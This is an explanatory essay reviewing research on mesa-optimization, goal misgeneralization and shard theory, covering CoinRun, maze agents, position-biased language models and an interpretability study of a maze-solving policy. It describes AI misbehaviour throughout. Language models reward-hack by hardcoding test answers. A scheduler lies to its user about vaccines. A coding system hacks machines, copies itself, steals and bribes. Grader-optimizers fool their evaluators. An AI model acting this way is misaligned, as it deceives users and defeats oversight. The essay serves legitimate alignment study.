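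Evolution was Vendrov's other exception. DNA holds instructions for growing a brain, which are much shorter than a list of every connection would be, so evolution is under pressure to find compact designs. This constraint is often called the genomic bottleneck. Hubinger and colleagues had noticed it too, calling it an information funnel, and agreed that ordinary deep learning lacks one because it sets every parameter directly. If the bottleneck is why evolution produced brains that search, human brains are weak evidence about what gradient descent will produce. Vendrov added that future training methods might also have a bottleneck, for instance if developers spread training across many computers with slow connections between them.

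A commenter on Vendrov's post thought this overstated the bottleneck. The commenter said that search seems central to what people can do, and challenged anyone who disagreed to describe an algorithm that is about as capable as a person and doesn't search. Vendrov admitted to having only a vague suggestion, layered controllers, but doubted that search is what sets people apart from other animals. Language and imitation let people accumulate knowledge over generations, which could explain much of their success even if individuals aren't especially good at searching. The commenter replied that culture and search can both matter, which is surely right but leaves open how much of either a training process would find.

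### Reusing one search for many problems

Wentworth offered two more reasons to expect search, neither of which depends on a single policy being long and complicated. One is that heuristics like ignoring a maze's walls serve many goals, so a network only has to learn them once. A search guided by such heuristics needs to examine far fewer candidates, so it takes much less computation than Vendrov assumed.

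The other reason is that problems contain smaller problems of the same kind, as long routes contain shorter ones. A network could learn separate machinery for each subproblem, or it could learn one search that accepts any destination and reuse it. The single search is much more compact. This favours a retargetable search even if the network only ever has one final goal, because the subgoals keep changing.

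Vendrov called the point about heuristics a strong argument and thought the point about subproblems was even stronger, but only for recurrent networks, which can feed their results back through the same parameters. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, aren't recurrent in this way because they pass information through a fixed series of layers, each with its own parameters.

Kees and janus explained that a transformer can take only a limited number of sequential steps to make one prediction, so it can't run a search that needs more. It also can't send information back to an earlier layer to reuse the machinery there. If a search needs to evaluate positions at five different stages, the model has to learn five separate copies of the evaluator, each in a different layer. This duplication makes search less compact, and compactness was the reason for expecting training to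 produce it.

The limit applies to one prediction at a time. A language model that writes out its working runs the same parameters again for every word, and it can use everything it has written so far. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that the ability to save and recall results would make mesa-optimization more likely, since it gives a network more time to finish a calculation. But if a model saves its results as text, some of the search happens in that text, and the computation inside the network might still be mostly heuristics.

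### Getting there in small steps

Gradient descent might not find a searching network, even if one would score best. It moves in small steps, so it needs a path along which almost every step helps. Hubinger and colleagues called this reachability, and pointed out that a network might need a large part of a search algorithm before the algorithm helps at all. A partial search could be worse than none if it uses up compute and recommends bad moves.

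On the other hand, training can build some searches gradually. A program moving on a grid benefits from comparing the squares one move away, and benefits more from comparing those two moves away. Kees and janus suggested that gradient descent may also favour separate modules, because it can improve one without breaking the others. If so, search should be easier for training to reach than it first appears, at least where a shallow version is useful.

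Learning to predict people could also lead a network to search. Such a network has to model creatures that plan, and Hubinger and colleagues thought it could probably use the same machinery to plan for itself. A commenter tested this argument by replacing planning with other activities. Reasoning about photosynthesis doesn't enable a system to photosynthesize, but a system that can reason about arithmetic may be able to do some, though perhaps not with the same machinery. Planning seems closer to arithmetic, since working out what a good planner would do usually involves working out a good plan. However, a network could predict most human behaviour from habits it has seen before, without planning anything.

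Developers can also reduce the pressure on a network to learn search. If they build a tree search into the system by hand, as the designers of the best chess and Go programs did, the network has less to gain from learning its own. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that training many narrow systems instead of one general system would also help, because each would face less variety.

### Can the smallest circuit contain a search?

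If search takes a lot of computing time, penalizing that time should discourage search. Hubinger and colleagues thought so, and conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer, though they called the conjecture speculative. A circuit here is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, and the smallest is the one with the fewest gates.

The question came from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose *Open question* (2018) uses the word "daemon" for a system that has its own goals and predicts well only because doing so currently serves them. Such a system has to work out, in effect, whether it should predict well. A smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and simply predict well, and it would also be safer because it could never decide to do otherwise. Christiano found this intuitive but couldn't prove it. One obstacle is that the daemon's reasoning might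 be so mixed with the useful calculations that no efficient procedure could separate them.

Hubinger argued the other side in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). A circuit might have to solve many problems of the form "here are some labelled pictures, now classify this new one". If storing the answer to each problem takes 1,000 gates and a general learning algorithm takes a million, the learning algorithm is smaller once there are more than a thousand problems. So for a varied enough set of problems, the smallest circuit would contain a process that searches for a good model and runs it. That process is fast, but the models it finds needn't be the fastest ones, so the pressure for speed doesn't apply to them. One of them could be deceptive, which here means roughly that it does well in training and then causes serious harm elsewhere.

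The post includes a formal proof, but its case for search rests on the informal claim that learning comes to require a smaller circuit than storing answers. The proof assumes a collection of tasks whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively on at least one of them, and shows how to combine the tasks into a single task with the same property. A commenter pointed out that the proof never uses the assumption that the circuit searches, or anything specific about deception.

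Another commenter on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* doubted that claim. The commenter argued that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write a program that recognizes images directly, but that such a program would be faster. The smallest circuit is by definition the best one possible, even if nobody could find it, so it could just contain the right heuristics. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. There are too many such functions for a table to cover, and Hubinger found it hard to imagine beating something like gradient descent. The commenter agreed about the table but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to do better.

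For any program that runs for t steps, a circuit with roughly t² gates can do the same computation. A table of answers can double in size with every extra bit of input. So if a search runs reasonably quickly, a circuit that performs it can be far smaller than a table of its results. If the search takes exponentially long, the circuit has no clear size advantage. In either case, some shortcut might be smaller than both, and nobody has a general way to show that none exists.

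The smallest circuit might be dangerous even if it never searches. Suppose an agent plans its moves by search, and someone finds a smaller circuit that makes the same moves in every situation. The circuit has the agent's policy, including anything harmful in it. A penalty on computing time would have removed the search without changing the behaviour.

Ordinary training doesn't select for the smallest circuit. Vendrov noted that a network of fixed size uses the same amount of computation whatever it has learned, so gradient descent doesn't favour circuits that need less. The network's size matters only when a search wouldn't fit in it or would crowd out something more useful.

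### What each argument predicts

In the toy model, the amount of search depends on how varied the situations are, and beyond a certain point more training doesn't increase it. With a hundred situations and the original cost of x², raising P from 10,000 to 1,000,000 leaves the best x at 50, while the tuning for each situation rises from 75 bits to 9,975. Training for longer on the same tasks should therefore mostly improve heuristics, while adding tasks with little in common should produce more search.

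The compression argument predicts that search can develop even in a network trained on a narrow task, provided the answers are long and a short procedure generates them. Vendrov would expect heuristics there if the task has shortcuts. Both views predict search in a network trained on random mazes, so finding it there wouldn't help much in deciding between them. Tasks full of regularities, such as writing ordinary prose, would be a better test.

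If Wentworth is right about subproblems, researchers should find a component that takes a goal as input and works for many goals. In a transformer, they might instead find several similar components at different depths, since the network can't reuse a single one.

People also disagree about whether larger networks are more likely to use search. Hubinger and colleagues expected larger networks to be more likely to contain mesa-optimizers because they can represent more algorithms, but also thought that a tight limit on size would push training towards compact policies. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* suspected that if a network seemed to be running a tree search, training a larger one in the same way would make the search disappear, because the larger network would have room for enough heuristics to do without it.

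*Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts something in between, a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like abilities. It compares this to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster probably has no time for a proper tree search and relies on intuition built up over years of slower searching. If trained networks are like this, researchers could find a few real comparisons between candidate moves and still learn little about where most of the network's skill comes from.

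## Can a policy without search competently pursue the wrong goal?

Barnett's case against the term "mesa-optimizer" at first lacked an example of a system that goes wrong in a dangerous way without searching. He later offered the switch-case agent, named after a programming construct that picks one of several branches. The agent repeatedly identifies which of several situations it is in and carries out the actions stored for that situation. It never proposes alternatives or scores them.

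His concrete version flies a lunar lander in a simple simulation. The agent gets its reward for landing on a pad, and what makes a patch of ground a pad is the pair of flags around it. But every pad in training also happens to be red. Training might then produce a program with three rules:

| Where the red ground is | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
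| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

Suppose the lander arrives at a site with blue pads and a red crater to its right. The second rule applies, so the left thruster fires harder and pushes the lander to the right. The lander checks again, finds the red ground still to its right, and repeats. Once the crater is directly below, both thrusters drop to 35% and the lander sinks into it. If it drifts too far, the rule for the other side brings it back. In Demski's terms, this is a controller. It can reach a red crater from positions that weren't in its training, without comparing any flight paths.

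Barnett anticipated the objection that landing safely in a crater is hardly a catastrophe. He suggested instead imagining a rover that drives into the crater when it should stop and wait for instructions.

Barnett, who first described the lander as mistaking the crater for a pad, concluded that "it is mistaken about pads" and "it has the wrong goal" describe the same program equally well. Better information normally fixes a mistake, but it wouldn't fix this failure. The lander was right about where the red ground was, so a sharper camera would only make it better at reaching the crater. A perfect flag detector wouldn't help either, because none of the lander's three rules uses flags. Calling the failure a mistake therefore gives no reason to expect the lander to correct itself as it learns more.

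### Is a set of rules an objective?

Hubinger thought this sounded like ordinary optimization in which a switch statement selects the objective, which would fit neatly into the mesa-optimizer framework. An objective can have a separate piece for each kind of situation. Hubinger found such objectives natural and didn't expect them to be much harder to find inside a network, since a fixed switch statement is simple to read.

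Barnett asked how the switch statement was supposed to determine an objective. Suppose someone tells a person to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One could invent a single quantity that the person maximizes in both cases, but it would be strange. One could likewise say that a calculator maximizes the probability of printing whatever its source code makes it print. An objective with so many special cases explains no more than the code does. *Risks from Learned Optimization* had made much the same point about the bottle cap.

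The disagreement matters in practice because developers can't check a network by finding and reading its objective if it has none. Barnett expected the problem to get worse when the if-statements are nested and sit inside a larger loop.

The coin example supports Hubinger's position better than Barnett's. Once the coin has landed, a person who has to become a doctor will compare medical schools and plan around exams, which is a search with an objective. The lander has only a pair of thruster settings once its branch is chosen. "Piecewise objective" fairly describes an agent whose branches contain searches, but it adds nothing when the branches contain fixed actions. "Land on red ground" is still a useful behavioural objective to ascribe to the lander, because it predicts what the lander will do at a new site, but no part of the program uses it to score options.

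Hubinger worried more about an agent whose objective keeps changing in response to its own optimization. People seem to work like this, and such an agent could be very hard to interpret. But he thought that even this agent would get its robust capabilities from search. He had the same main objection to the lander. It is easy to build a toy that steers to the wrong place without searching, but he thought that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk still need optimization. He remained "pretty uncertain" about this.

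### Adding subroutines

Barnett's answer was to keep the loop and make the branches more powerful. The agent could call a vast number of subroutines, including ones that prove a given theorem or compute the fastest route to Paris. Because the subroutines can be arbitrarily complex, he saw no fundamental barrier to high competence.

Another commenter pointed out that computing the fastest route to Paris involves search. The commenter said the example works only if none of the subroutines searches over actions and they don't add up to a search when the agent calls them in its usual order. (Ants show how parts might add up to a search. Someone else noted that a colony carries out a kind of search through the combined behaviour of many ants, whether or not any single ant searches.) A big enough lookup table would meet both conditions, but the commenter doubted that it could compete with agents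 that search at least as much as people do, and asked why evolution produced people who search if bundles of heuristics work equally well.

The commenter also sketched a program with two reflexes, one for pain and one for the sight of an attractive mate. In every other situation, it searches for the action that should lead to the most grandchildren. Deleting the reflexes would change nothing relevant to a discussion of optimizers.

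Barnett replied that he had never excluded search from the subroutines. He meant that the misaligned part is the outer loop, which decides which subroutine to run and when. The route planner could work perfectly and still plan a trip that nobody wanted. Such an agent would be a counterexample to the claim that inner alignment failures come only from a search with the wrong objective. The commenter had thought Barnett meant agents with no search at all, and accepted this clarification.

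Barnett was right that a wrong goal can be outside the search, as in Shah's system that calls a search, but this doesn't answer Hubinger's objection about capabilities. The lander works without search but can do very little. The scaled-up agent is far more capable, and much of that capability may come from subroutines that search.

### Keys, chests and coins

Barnett also suggested training an agent to open chests and seeing whether it hoards keys instead. The agent moves through a maze, picking up any key it touches. Each key opens one chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there are many chests and few keys, so an agent that only collects keys will keep running into chests and score well. In the test there are many keys and few chests. Barnett compared hoarding keys to people's craving for calories, which made sense when food was scarce. One commenter expected hoarding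 mainly in agents that can see only the nearby squares, since an agent that sees the whole maze could learn to fetch the nearest key and then go to the nearest chest.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built this maze and trained an agent on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

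Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

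They called this goal misgeneralization, a name Shah had suggested. As in the red-door maze, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that got stuck or ran into enemies would instead have failed to generalize its capabilities.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomization reduced it further. Widening the range of positions also worked in a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), where agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

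The original agent seems to have learned to move right, rather than to run to the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues let the character walk through the end wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the original experiment to explain goal misgeneralization, but it describes the agent as heading for the coin's old location, which doesn't quite fit this result.

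The wall test also gives a little evidence about mechanism. The training method uses an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin used to be, and its estimates didn't discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. A system that chose its moves by looking for the states its critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. The actor did neither, so the one component that explicitly evaluates states wasn't controlling the character. The actor could still contain some other objective.

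### A definition that ignores mechanism

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour. They compare two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes through its environment. The path could come from an "agent" pursuing some reward function R, or from a "device" following some fixed mapping d from observations to actions.

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

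Each η is a prior, the weight an observer gives to a reward function or a mapping before seeing the path. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are still more probable, on average, under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

In a test on artificial paths through a grid, the definition gave a 0.9999 probability of "agent" to a path that went straight to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route. The step rule from the earlier grid example moves towards a stored target without comparing anything. On an open grid, it would also go straight to the old location and would presumably pass as an agent, so passing this test isn't evidence of search.

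The paper states that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, and that its experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The experiments also do not show that search was absent. The networks were feedforward, so, like a transformer making a single prediction, they could have run a short search but not a long one. The lander's three rules already show that a program without search can competently steer to the wrong place. The experiments show that ordinary training, with a correct reward, does produce policies that behave like the lander.

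Shah and colleagues deliberately dropped the 2019 paper's assumptions about structure. They say a model misgeneralizes its goal if it could do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little extra tuning, but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. Their definition doesn't require the model to represent that goal anywhere.

One of their cases closely resembles the lander. An agent in a 3D world has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changes every time. During training, a partner bot often visits them correctly, so the agent learns to follow it. The researchers then substituted a bot that always goes in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles, collecting repeated penalties, and did far worse than if it had moved at random. It could see its own past rewards, so it had enough information to tell that something was wrong. But it had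 learned to follow the partner, and the penalties didn't change that. The agent's developers didn't intend to produce this failure, which makes it more telling than the many examples that researchers designed for the purpose.

Shah and colleagues also report a case without reinforcement learning. They prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten worked examples of evaluating an expression after asking the user for the values of two unknown variables. When the expression was "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher still output the question "What's 6?" before the answer. They describe the unintended goal as asking the user at least one question. That stretches the word "goal", since a habit of opening with a question would explain the result just as well. A definition based only on behaviour will include some cases as weak as this one.

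### When the right goal is only slightly better

Goal misgeneralization might persist even when training is reasonably varied, although 2% of levels can fix CoinRun. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, and let α be the fraction of training levels in which the intended and unintended goals call for different behaviour. A policy that pursues the unintended goal perfectly loses at most 1 point on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Training rarely finds the best policy. If it stops within some margin ε of the best score, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at a policy that pursues the unintended goal.

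In the main example, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in one level out of a hundred, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most a hundredth of a point on average. Ordinary training kept producing corner-seeking mice until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. The threshold was also about 10% in a version of keys and chests, but only about 1% in a maze where the cheese was usually on a dish.

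The proposed remedy is to have an adversary choose the training levels that maximize the policy's regret, which is the gap between its score and the best possible score. A perfect policy would have no regret on any level, so a policy within ε of that ideal has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one it meets after training. This guarantee assumes that the adversary can find or build the levels where regret is high, and that the reward is correct on them.

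In practice, adversarial training worked with much rarer warning levels than ordinary training needed. With 1% warning levels, every adversarial method tested solved the cheese-in-the-corner maze. The keys-and-chests task was harder, and one adversarial method did worse there than ordinary training because it had to estimate the best possible score from experience and did so badly.

The problem is worse when training contains no revealing levels at all. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals have the same best policies in every training situation but diverge sharply in some other situation, training may produce a highly capable agent with the wrong goal. The agent in the proof has a correct model of its world in every respect except what it values, which is an extreme case of Barnett's point about knowledge. Neither this argument nor the one about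 α depends on whether the policy searches. Both establish only that training can produce the wrong goal, not how often it would.

### Which wrong goal?

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goals training produces. They trained 108 agents to reach a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained most of them again with a different object. Finally, they tested each agent on all 276 pairings of 24 objects, many of which it had never seen.

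Nothing in training required sensible behaviour here, but the agents' choices were largely consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the chance of choosing object A over object B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

so that a one-point lead gives a 73% chance. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the others. Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second, even when the second stage no longer rewarded them.

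This bears on the assumption in the 2019 paper's footnote that search is what makes coherent objectives likely. The agents were small image-processing networks with fairly coherent preferences. They could have chosen the higher-scoring object by comparing candidates, or each colour and shape could simply have attracted them with a certain strength, which would be closer to shard theory. Brown and Young didn't look inside the networks to find out which.

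Their results also show how hard it is to predict from one experiment which wrong goal an agent will pursue in another. Their agents relied more on shape than on colour, but when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it matched the colour and went for the gem 89% of the time.

### Language models that always answer "A"

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a version of CoinRun for language models. They used reinforcement learning to train models on multiple-choice maths problems in which the right answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. One small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, roughly chance. When the options were shuffled during training instead,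 the same model got about 67%.

The model could still do the maths. In 29% of the test problems, its written reasoning contained the correct number, but it selected a wrong option, usually A. Like the agent following the bad partner, it had the right information, but its rule for choosing an answer didn't use it. The model also applied this rule to subjects that weren't in the training. In one test prompt, it chose a harmful option 84% of the time when that option was labelled A, and never when it was labelled B.

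Choosing A takes no skill, so this is a weaker case of competent pursuit than CoinRun, where the agent needs its skills to reach the wrong place. Scale may help within the Qwen2.5 family, where larger models mostly kept solving the problems. But Llama 3.1-8B dropped from 82% to 31%, even though it is larger than one of the Qwen models that kept solving them.

### From toy failures to dangerous ones

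These experiments do not answer Hubinger's objection about capabilities, because a short list of rules could plausibly make an agent run right, collect keys or pick option A. Shah and colleagues noted that their examples provide little evidence about how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice, and called for work on how it changes with scale.

"Goal Misgeneralization" uses two hypothetical stories to connect the toy cases to catastrophe. In the milder one, an AI scheduler learns before the Covid-19 pandemic to book restaurant meetings for a user named Alice. When she asks for a video call during the pandemic, it persuades her to meet at a restaurant by telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. A heuristic policy might do this if it had learned that reassurance gets bookings accepted.

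In the other story, a coding system has learned to get people to click the "merge" button that accepts its work. For a long time, the best way to do that is to write good code. Eventually the system finds a better plan, which is to hack into other computers to run copies of itself, steal billions of dollars, and bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues thought the story quite implausible as written, but knew of no technical reason to rule out such a catastrophe. They define goal misgeneralization without mentioning search, yet the harm here comes from a plan that training never rewarded. A system made only of learned rules could follow that plan if its rules happened to cover each step, but it is much less clear how it would come up with the plan.

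## How could context-triggered values pursue goals?

A system made of learned rules could make a new plan if one of its rules was to start planning. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, describes minds that work roughly this way. A shard is a learned computation that is active in some contexts and pushes behaviour towards outcomes that led to reward in the past. A person might have a shard for candy, one for doing well at school and one for friends. On this view, the person's values are these influences on behaviour, with no single objective behind them.

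Pope and Turner started with people, but it's unclear how well shard theory fits them. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compared the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. Its emphasis on context matched some kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but the theory left out top-down influences, which may make the brain's learning of values less local than shards suggest. Neural networks are an easier case because developers know exactly what the training algorithm does.

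### How reward strengthens a computation

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) treats reward as something that changes the agent, rather than something the agent wants. It calls an agent rewarded for eating pizza a "reward optimizer" if the agent reliably prefers the reward without the pizza to the pizza without the reward. Turner argued that reinforcement learning wouldn't produce agents that mainly seek reward for its own sake. In 2023 he limited this claim to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly according to reward, without using a model of the world to plan.

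A toy example shows how these methods work. A mouse reaches a fork in a maze. It has two computations that affect which way it goes. One is active when there is cheese in view, and favours the branch that leads to the cheese. The other always favours the branch that leads to the top right corner. Call their strengths c and k, and let x be how active the cheese computation is. If the cheese is in the corner, both computations favour the same branch, and the mouse takes it with probability

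$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(cx + k)}}$$

Let both strengths start at 0 and let x be 1, so the mouse has a 50% chance of going the right way. It does so and gets a reward, R, of 1. REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, then changes each strength in proportion to how much that strength affected the choice:

$$\Delta c = \eta R (1-p)x, \qquad \Delta k = \eta R (1-p)$$

With a step size η of 1, both strengths rise to 0.5, and the mouse's chance of going the right way next time is 73%. A second reward raises it to 82%. If the cheese computation had been inactive (x = 0), its strength would have stayed the same. So the reward strengthens any computation that was active and pushing towards the rewarded action, whether or not it had anything to do with cheese.

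The changes get smaller as p approaches 1. Once the mouse reliably gets the cheese, training does very little to separate the two computations, and the mouse keeps both.

If the cheese is down one branch and the corner is down the other, the probability that the mouse goes for the cheese depends on cx − k. If training has left both strengths, c and k, at 2, and x is 1.5 when the cheese is close and 0.5 when it is far, the mouse goes for close cheese 73% of the time and distant cheese 27% of the time. In shard theory's terms, the computations "bid" for different actions, meaning that each one adds to the score of a particular action.

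Language models often "reward hack", meaning that they score well without doing what their developers wanted, which seems to count against Turner's claim about reward. In a later defence, Turner replied that these models almost always find an unintended solution, such as writing a test's expected answers into their code, rather than searching for whatever input would get the highest score from the reward model. These behaviours do differ, and a shard for passing tests would explain the cheating. But a model that reliably chose passing the tests over doing the task would nearly meet the 2022 essay's definition of a reward optimizer.

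### How a shard can start a plan

The toy mouse's computations directly affect its next move, as the lunar lander's rules did. A shard can also influence what the agent thinks about. Turner (who posts as TurnTrout) suggested that valuing candy might consist of a few thousand small rules, formed by tens of thousands of rewards over a lifetime. One rule makes the person grab candy they can see. Another makes them salivate if they hear the word "candy" while hungry. When they are hungry, low on sugar and considering a plan that could lead to candy, a third rule gives their general planning ability the subgoal of getting some.

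The person would still value candy without the salivation rule, or if the rule required a different level of hunger. Turner concluded that values don't have to be perfect to work. Charles Foster pointed out the drawback that an influence an AI learns in one context might not activate in another where its developers want it.

In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Turner illustrated how such values could produce a plan with a story about a boy whose mother has somehow given him shards for working hard and behaving well. At school, his friends are talking about the video game Fortnite. His world model predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about the game during maths. The hard-work shard bids against staying because he would learn less. His planning machinery then looks for what would cause the distraction and how to remove it, and arrives at a plan to get away from his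 friends. He asks someone about a homework problem and starts walking off.

The boy pursues a goal over several steps, in a situation nobody trained him for, without ever scoring his whole future by one standard. His planner would have worked just as well for gaming if his gaming shard had been in control. This closely resembles Shah's system that calls a search, with shards determining what to search for.

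So a shard agent may well search. Turner also wrote rough code for an agent that values diamonds. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing and generates five possible changes. It predicts what each would lead to, accepts the first one that its diamond shard rates as an improvement, and repeats until it can't find another. Turner said the code leaves a lot out, but the procedure it does include is an internal search by the 2019 definition. With many shards, the objective guiding the search would depend on which ones were active. Shard theory therefore differs from the mesa-optimizer framework mostly on whether one fixed objective controls the whole system.

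### Planning for a value and planning for a score

Turner contrasted the boy, whom he called "value-child", with an "evaluation-child", whose mother makes him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. Both boys make plans and can rate them. Value-child uses ratings to help him work hard, while evaluation-child's goal is a high rating. If evaluation-child could get that rating by fooling his mother, he would have no reason to prefer studying.

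Turner calls an agent like the second boy a grader-optimizer because it looks for the plan its evaluator, or grader, scores highest. He has several reasons for thinking this design is more fragile.

One is the optimizer's curse. Every evaluator makes errors, so the plan with the highest score tends to be one that the evaluator has overrated. Suppose that all the plans are equally good and that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest-scoring of three plans will be overrated by 0.85 points, the highest-scoring of a thousand by 3.2, and the highest-scoring of a million by 4.9. Turner wasn't very worried about someone who is choosing between three research projects and happens to be grumpy while thinking about one of them.

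The errors can be much worse than a bell curve suggests, because a grader-optimizer has an incentive to find inputs that fool its evaluator. For example, it might think of a plan involving a superintelligence whose arguments would persuade anyone evaluating the plan to approve it. Developers would need an evaluator that is right about every plan the agent can come up with. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that can withstand an agent of comparable intelligence.

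The design also wastes effort, because one part of the system searches for ways to fool another, which must be protected against them. Value-child has no such conflict. If he can predict his own thinking, he can avoid lines of thought that would mislead him, because being misled would result in less work. Turner compared two people fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. He expected that either would make diamonds if they became superintelligent, despite their slightly different goals, but that an AI seeking high evaluations of its diamond plans would not.

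One objection is that the diamond agent in Turner's code also has an evaluator, so it too will start selecting for errors if it generates a million changes to its plan instead of five. Turner imagined the AI researcher Nate Soares making this point by saying that getting smarter looks a lot like considering more options. Turner replied that an AI that cares about diamonds wouldn't want to get smarter in a way that led it to delude itself, since that would mean fewer diamonds.

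This works if the AI can tell which ways of thinking would delude it, but whether it works for gradual errors is less clear. Suppose the AI is looking for cheaper ways to make diamonds and considers allowing a few impurities. At some point the product is no longer a diamond, and as the AI searches for more savings, it will keep moving towards the cases where its concept of a diamond is least reliable. Turner's distinction does seem to remove the incentive to fool the evaluator deliberately, but ordinary errors remain, and more search makes them worse.

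Avoiding this fragility doesn't make an agent safe. Turner wrote that if a superintelligent agent mainly values paperclips, people end up dead even if its values work exactly as shard theory describes.

### A mouse with two goals

Turner also supervised an attempt to find goals inside a real network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a virtual mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). The mouse sees the whole maze as a small picture and moves one square at a time. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five squares in the top right corner, and the mouse got a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese.

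Mini and colleagues then put the cheese elsewhere, in about 5,000 mazes where the mouse came to a fork and had to choose between heading for the cheese and heading for the corner. It reached the cheese in 71% of them. In many of the others it ran to the corner, and in some it went to neither. Three distances helped predict what it would do: the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. A statistical model using these was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

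Mini and colleagues concluded that the mouse had several goals and that the context determined which one it pursued. But a planner with one fixed objective could produce part of this pattern. If it valued both the cheese and the corner but preferred rewards that came sooner, it would also go for cheese a few steps away and ignore cheese far off.

The effect of straight-line distance is harder to explain that way. Cheese just behind a wall can look close but be many steps away, and only the steps matter to a planner that minimizes travel time. Yet straight-line distance helped predict the mouse's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. This looks more like a computation that is more active when cheese appears nearby. A single objective could still fit the behavior, but it would have to make the value of cheese depend on how close it looked from the fork.

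### Moving the goal from inside

Mini and colleagues also looked at the network's activations, the numbers it calculates in turning a picture of the maze into a move. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high numbers followed the cheese when it moved.

To test whether the channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced the channels' contents with those from a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly through the cheese's position, but also through other things.

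The researchers then edited the network directly. They set one activation out of 32,768, at a chosen spot in one channel, to 5.5. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But it was hard to send the mouse to some places, especially those far from its usual route to the top right corner, and it sometimes ignored the edit just as it sometimes ignored cheese.

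To measure this, the researchers removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated the typical probability that the mouse would take the next step on the direct route. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Even at 0.695 per step, the mouse would follow a ten-step route without a wrong move less than 3% of the time, although it could still wander and arrive later. Moving the cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

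The researchers also measured how the cheese's presence changed the network's activations. When they subtracted this change from the activations, the mouse went for the cheese much less often. Adding it didn't make the mouse go for the cheese more often. A similar edit for the top right corner worked only when they added the change.

The 11 channels might hold the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, rather than its desire for cheese. Changing either the belief or the desire would send the mouse somewhere else, so a change in where it goes doesn't show which one the channels hold. Subtracting the cheese's effect often made the mouse behave as though it couldn't see any cheese. The desire, if there is one, could be in the later layers that turn the cheese's location into a move.

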